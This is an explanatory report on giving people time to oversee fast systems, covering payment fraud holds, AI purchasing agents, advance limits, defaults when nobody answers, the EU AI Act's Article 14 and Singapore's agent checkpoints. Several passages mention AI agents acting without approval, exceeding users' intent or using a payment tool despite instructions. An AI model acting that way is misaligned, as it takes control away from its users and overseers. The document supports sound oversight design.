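### Instant payments and delays for fraud

Ordinary bank payments used to take a day or more, which gave people some time to stop them. EU rules now require an instant payment to reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant payments and, before sending one, check whether the recipient's name matches the account number.

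If the names don't match, the bank warns the customer, who can still go ahead. This moves the human check to before the ten seconds begin, so the customer can take as long as they like, though a fraudster on the phone may be telling them to hurry.

Since October 2024, Britain has also let banks delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or somebody else. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the customer's order, and can hold the payment until the end of the fourth. This deadline is a policy choice, and most customers do not wait longer because the delay applies only to suspicious payments.

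If the money has already gone, the banks usually reimburse British victims of this kind of fraud up to £85,000, normally within five business days. Reimbursement compensates the victim, but the thief may keep the stolen money. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to use the delay.

### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency has no bank that can hold a suspicious payment. A network of computers records each transfer in a shared ledger, the *blockchain*. Bitcoin's network adds a new block of transfers about every ten minutes. A sender can sometimes replace a payment before it enters a block. Reversing the payment is practically impossible after several blocks, so people who receive large payments often wait for six blocks before they rely on the money.

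Victims can still ask others to freeze the money. The companies that issue some *stablecoins*, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can block tokens held at a particular address. Exchanges can freeze stolen coins when a thief tries to sell them. Both depend on someone tracing the money before the thief moves it again.

The theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how little this may recover. Several people had to approve the transfer, but hackers had altered the software they used, so it looked like a routine one. The approvers could have taken longer, but that would not have helped unless they had checked the transaction by some other means. Stolen coins can be followed on a public blockchain even when nobody can take them back. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that about 69% of the money was still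 traceable, 28% was not, and only about 4% was frozen.

### AI agents that trade and pay

AI agents can now place trades and buy things for their users, and existing rules cover much of this. The market access rule applies to an order whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent chose it, so a broker must block an agent's order if it exceeds the broker's limits. In its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what their users intended. It suggested that firms consider limiting what agents can do, recording their actions and deciding where a person should step in, but it did not set a minimum time for review.

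Payment companies have begun to build the same choices into their technology. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, distinguishes purchases the user is present to approve from those the agent makes alone. A user who is present signs off the exact basket and price. Otherwise, the user signs instructions beforehand, such as a maximum price for concert tickets. The signed record can help settle a dispute about what the user allowed, but it does not make the payment reversible.

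Advance instructions suit purchases where speed matters, such as tickets that may sell out while the buyer is asleep. They work less well where the user has to compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 Microsoft study, had AI agents buy from one another in a simulated market. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding fast gave sellers a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than offering better quality. Newer models may choose more carefully, but if many agents favour the first offer, sellers will compete on speed, and a seller who waits for a person to check an offer will lose business.

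It is also unclear who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands its instructions. American customers who lose a bank card can limit their loss to $50 by telling the bank within two business days of finding out. That protection covers unauthorised transfers, but a bank may argue that a customer who gave an agent access to the account authorised whatever it bought. The customer would then have to rely on the shop's refund policy.

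Errors could be harder to contain when many agents make them at once. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot stop an instantaneous, irreversible act, and they also model what happens when many institutions build their agents on the same AI model. Suppose 100 funds each use an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any day. If the faults are independent, about one agent fails per day, and the other 99 can trade against its mistakes. If all 100 share a model and the fault lies in that model, they all fail together on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days.

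The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous. If all the agents sold at once, the market would have few buyers left, as in May 2010. Adding more funds with the same model would not spread the risk. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend acting before a crisis begins to limit how far institutions depend on any one model. Their analysis does not show how much sharing is too much, and firms that use the same AI model may still give it different instructions and data. A market-wide halt would give people 15 minutes to switch the agents off, but they would first have to work out that the agents were the cause.

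## Advance limits, delays and what happens when nobody answers

When a system is too fast for anyone to stop, people may still be able to control it by deciding beforehand what it may do. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People know which situations the system will meet.
2. They can state limits that lead to acceptable results in those situations.
3. The system keeps to the limits.

If all three hold, nobody needs to intervene while the system runs, so its speed does not matter. A lift that cannot move with its doors open is controlled this way, and nobody feels the need to approve each journey.

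In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) call this *prior control*, because people decide before a moral problem arises. Under *realtime control*, they decide as it arises or shortly before. People deciding in real time can see the actual situation but may have little time to think, while people deciding in advance have time to think but must predict the situation, which they do less accurately the further ahead they decide. The researchers therefore recommend settling as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping realtime control for last-minute adjustments. For example, an officer could forbid a surveillance drone beforehand to fly low over civilians, but still take over during the flight if something unexpected happened.

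Advance limits also spare people from having to give many approvals. In one study, eight soldiers tried out a simulated mission with robots. Several valued human control but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robots' actions. This helps explain why advance limits are attractive, but it does not show whether they work.

### Foreseeing the situation

People can foresee the situations a system will meet if they restrict where it operates. Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that shoots down missiles, can fire without human approval. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, navies use this mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Similarly, automatic load shedding on a power grid is reliable when the frequency falls, but its designers had not planned for the high voltage that brought down the Iberian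 grid.

For less predictable settings, Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that a commander sign an *advance control directive* before a military deploys an autonomous system. The directive would set out what the system may do while nobody can reach it. It would cover the missions and conditions the commander authorises, the risks they accept, their legal duties, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep. The commander would prepare by working through simulations with lawyers and technical experts. The simulations would slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that people could follow each decision.

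The model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment.

Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that a machine won't depart from the agreement. The first point is sound and explains why Goalkeeper's limits work. The second can be a drawback as well as an advantage, because a machine can do harm by following an outdated plan. Commanders, unlike patients, also face an enemy looking for the situations they forgot. Devitt proposes the directive but does not test it.

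### Limits that a machine can keep

A limit can fail even in a situation that people foresaw. "Do not fly low over civilians" is what the officer wants, but the drone can follow it only if it recognises civilians. "Stay above 100 metres over any street on this map" is much easier to follow, but it keeps the drone high over empty streets and lets it fly low over a crowded field. Limits that match what people want more closely usually require the machine to interpret more.

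van Diggelen and colleagues describe a range of such cases. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship has more to interpret. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more still. The team finds no clear boundary between carrying out a human decision and making a new one, so experts have to judge each case. If the vessel's instructions leave it to work out what a threat is, people have hardly limited it at all.

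A machine can also break a limit while appearing to keep it. In an example from Devitt, a sensor reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence, but the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it. Limits also have to cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that comes across people in a stranded boat should help them if this would reveal its position. If the directive only lists forbidden actions, the vessel may sail past without violating it.

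IMDA, the Singapore agency, recommends enforcing limits on AI agents through access controls rather than written instructions where possible, because an agent told not to use a payment tool may still use it if it has access. In one of the agency's case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each month's run, the human resources director sets which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total, and secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits. This is strong protection against a huge wrong payment, but a cap on the total would not by itself stop the agent from paying one employee too much and another too little.

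The argument for advance limits is convincing for narrow tasks with limits that are easy to measure, such as a maximum payment or a closed door. It gets weaker as tasks involve more varied situations and more interpretation. For those tasks, people still need a chance to intervene, and designers have to allow time for it.

### Six ways to make time

Suppose a heating company's software writes new settings for 10,000 home thermostats and sends them all out within two minutes. One day the settings crash every thermostat, and an engineer has to visit each home to restart it. The company finds out after 30 minutes, when customers phone. Staff then need 10 minutes to understand the problem, 15 to reach a manager who can decide to stop the software, and one to stop it. That makes 56 minutes in total, but the software finishes sending the settings in two, so the time margin is minus 54 minutes.

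Six design choices could help:

| Design | What it changes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Rules out the harmful act | The software can choose temperatures but cannot touch the settings that cause crashes |
| Staged action | Time available for everyone after the first group | 100 homes get the settings first and the rest an hour later |
| Hold before commitment | Time available for everyone | Staff can inspect the settings for an hour before any home gets them |
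| Early alarm | Detection | An alarm sounds one minute after thermostats go silent |
| Safe state | Understanding | Stopping leaves the other thermostats on their old settings, so staff can stop after two minutes and find the cause later |
| Named person with authority | Decision | The engineer on duty can decide in one minute, without a manager |

Narrow permissions work best here because nobody has to respond. If the company cannot rule out the fault this way, sending the settings in stages gives staff 60 minutes to save the other 9,900 homes, and they need 56. The alarm, the safe state and the engineer's authority then cut the time needed to five minutes. Without the stages, even five minutes would be too long, because every thermostat would have crashed after two.

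A hold can protect all 10,000 homes, but only if somebody spots the fault before the settings go out, and these settings may look normal until a thermostat crashes. Staging exposes the first 100 homes to the fault, but crashes there can reveal it before the rest get the settings. That makes staging a sensible choice for thermostats. Where the first mistake could kill someone, the company should test on a copy of the system instead.

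Both designs also delay good changes. If the new settings fix a dangerous fault in the boilers, 9,900 homes stay at risk for an extra hour. Once staff need only five minutes to respond, the company could shorten the wait to 15 minutes and still have 10 to spare. It should not cut the wait much further, because some responses will take far longer than usual.

Naming one person matters. Gaube and colleagues worked through an example of hiring software with two official overseers and found a risk that neither would act because they shared the responsibility.

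### When nobody answers

Any system that waits for a person's answer needs a *default on silence*, a rule for what it does if no answer comes before the deadline. It can hold (leave things as they are), proceed with the next step, or reverse a step it has already taken. A system that needs a person's approval to act holds if nobody answers, while one that acts unless a person vetoes the step proceeds.

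The best default differs between the five domains, as these invented cases show:

| Unanswered question | Hold | Proceed | Reverse | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power grid:** software has connected one reactor to lower a rising voltage. Should it connect another? | The voltage may keep rising | It connects the second, and can disconnect it later | It disconnects the first, and the voltage rises faster | Proceed |
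| **War:** an autonomous aircraft has flown to a suspected weapons store. Should it attack? | It circles until fuel runs low | It may destroy a family's home | It flies back, and the weapons may be gone tomorrow | Hold, then reverse |
| **Medicine:** software has paused a morphine pump because a patient's breathing has slowed. Should it call the emergency team? | The patient may stop breathing | The team may come for a loose sensor | The pump restarts and may kill the patient | Proceed |
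| **Public benefits:** software has suspended a tenant's rent payments over a mismatched record. Should it end the claim? | The rent stays unpaid | The tenant loses the benefit | Payments resume, perhaps to someone who doesn't qualify | Reverse |
| **Finance:** a bank's software has paused a home buyer's deposit as a possible fraud. Should it cancel the payment? | The buyer may lose the home | The buyer has to start again | The money leaves, perhaps to a thief | Depends on the odds |

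Holding is dangerous on the grid and in the hospital because the situation gets worse while the system waits. The system should proceed in those two cases because the next step protects people and does little harm if it is wrong. In war the system should hold, because the next step could kill people by mistake. In the benefits case the software has already done the harm by suspending the payments, so an agency that cannot find anyone to confirm the suspension should lift it. The same reasoning supports paying Medicaid claimants' bills while they appeal.

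Small changes to a case can change which default is safer. If the paused pump contained a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure, leaving it paused for several minutes could be fatal, and restarting it might be safer. A single default for all of a hospital's pumps would therefore be wrong for some of them.

### The cost of waiting

For the home buyer, the choice between holding and releasing the payment depends on how likely fraud is and how much each mistake costs. Holding does less harm on average when:

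chance of fraud × loss from fraud > chance of no fraud × cost of delay

Suppose the deposit is £20,000, a thief would take all of it, and a hold would save it. If a late payment costs an honest buyer £500 in fees, the bank should hold the payment whenever the chance of fraud is above about 2.4%. If the delay would make the seller pull out and the buyer lose £5,000, the threshold rises to 20%. A bank that counts only the fraud it prevents would hold both payments at the slightest suspicion, and most of the people it harmed would be honest.

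The harm from delay can also rise suddenly. If the sale completes on Friday afternoon, waiting until noon that day may do the buyer no harm, but waiting until Monday may lose them the home. The bank could therefore hold the payment at first, try a second investigator well before noon, and only then apply its default. A default should be a last resort because it settles the case without anyone having looked at it.

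People may also arrange for nobody to answer. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that an enemy may deliberately interfere with radio signals. Jamming removes the veto if a weapon attacks unless someone stops it, and prevents the attack if the weapon holds fire until someone answers. A thief who knows that a bank releases payments after four unanswered hours can time a theft for a public holiday. Designers have to choose a default that they could accept even if someone triggered it on purpose.

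### Intervenability

People can temporarily change what a system does instead of letting it run unchanged or shutting it down. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses *intervenability* to mean that a system has controls for making such changes and seeing their effects.

Herrmann's example is the automatic braking system on lorries. It sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time, after which it switches back on by itself.

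Earlier work on such controls concerned continuous processes, such as a car parking itself. Herrmann extends the idea to decisions about separate cases, such as whether a warehouse should reorder a product. In both, interventions fall into six levels, according to how much planning they demand of the user:

| Level | What the user does | Continuous control | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
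| 1 | Pauses or rejects | Stops a parking car until children have passed | Delays an order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over or changes one decision | Drives past roadworks | Enters the special needs of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data or rules for now | Lowers the speed on a scenic road | Takes certain goods off priority delivery |
| 4 | Experiments | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Avoids a road to see whether deliveries get faster |
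| 5 | Changes what happens later | Reduces watering for several days | Delays some orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Weighs effects on other processes or cases | Delays several appliances until the sun is out | Puts an order on hold although other deliveries depend on it |

The time available limits which kinds of intervention people can use. A car keeps moving while its driver thinks, so the driver can usually do little more than pause it or take over. A buyer can work out a new rule while an order waits, if the company allows the delay. Designers of fast systems should therefore make the simplest interventions the easiest to reach. Herrmann does not measure how long each level takes, and derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments. No complete set of such controls exists yet, so nobody has tested whether they help.

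Automatic resumption is also a default that applies when nobody responds. It suits the lorry because the main danger is that the driver forgets to end the pause. It would be dangerous for the parking car, because the timer could run out with a child still behind it, so some pauses should last until the user ends them. Herrmann suggests that a system could end an intervention itself if the intervention might become dangerous. This might prevent an accident, but it lets the system override the person when their decisions conflict.

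### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

So far, the law specifies more about what overseers must be able to do than about how long they should have to do it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

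As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

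The last item is difficult because a designer has to know which state is safe. Whether it is safe to pause an infusion pump, for example, depends on the drug.

The article sets no general minimum time for any of this. Its most specific requirement is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate for purposes such as policing or border control. The article doesn't specify how much time they must have to do so.

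A single minimum time would make little sense for so many kinds of system. The five seconds that Viteznik proposed for weapons would be too short to check a benefit claim and could be too long to wait when a grid is failing. But the word "effectively" should still have some force. If overseers need a minute to understand a warning and the system acts after ten seconds, it is hard to see how they oversee it effectively, even with a stop button. A regulator could ask providers to show that overseers have more time than they need, without setting the same minimum for everyone.

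The Act also supports limits set beforehand. According to a recital, part of the Act's introductory explanation, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems should where appropriate have built-in constraints that they cannot override. A provider whose system is too fast for a human veto can cite this passage, but would still have to show that the constraints suit the situations the system will encounter.

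None of these duties applies yet, and the article's vague terms will remain largely untested until they do. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, migration and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervision were running late and had made compliance harder than expected.

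### Singapore's checkpoints for AI agents

Singapore's guidance for organisations that use AI agents is more specific about when to stop and ask. The first version, which IMDA published in January 2026, recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- actions with high stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
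- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the typical one
- anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain price

These checkpoints show a company where to place a hold, a decision Article 14 leaves to the provider. But they are only recommendations, while Article 14 will be binding. Singapore's guidance doesn't set a minimum time for review either. It recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, which take longer to understand.

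The January version's oversight section did not cover what an agent should do if nobody answered. In May, IMDA added that, by default, the agent should not act if its supervisors are unreachable or if it attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. The agency also suggested tracking how long people take to review an action.

The May version also includes a case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy needs an engineer's approval before it runs a system command, but the approval then covers that command for the rest of the project. Engineers don't have to approve the same command repeatedly, but their first approval becomes an advance limit, which may let through a command they never imagined. CodeBuddy therefore asks for approval again if a later command looks suspicious, for example because it writes to an unexpected file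 as well as fetching a document.

Denying unanswered requests is a good default for most of the actions on Singapore's list. Deleting the wrong database or making a wrong payment usually does more harm than acting late, and these actions can often wait until morning. The default works badly for an agent whose job is to prevent harm. If an agent that guards a hospital's network finds an intruder at 3 a.m. while its supervisor is asleep, denying its request to disconnect the infected computer lets the intruder keep working until morning. The hospital would do better to authorise that one step in advance, after checking that no patient's care depends on the computer.
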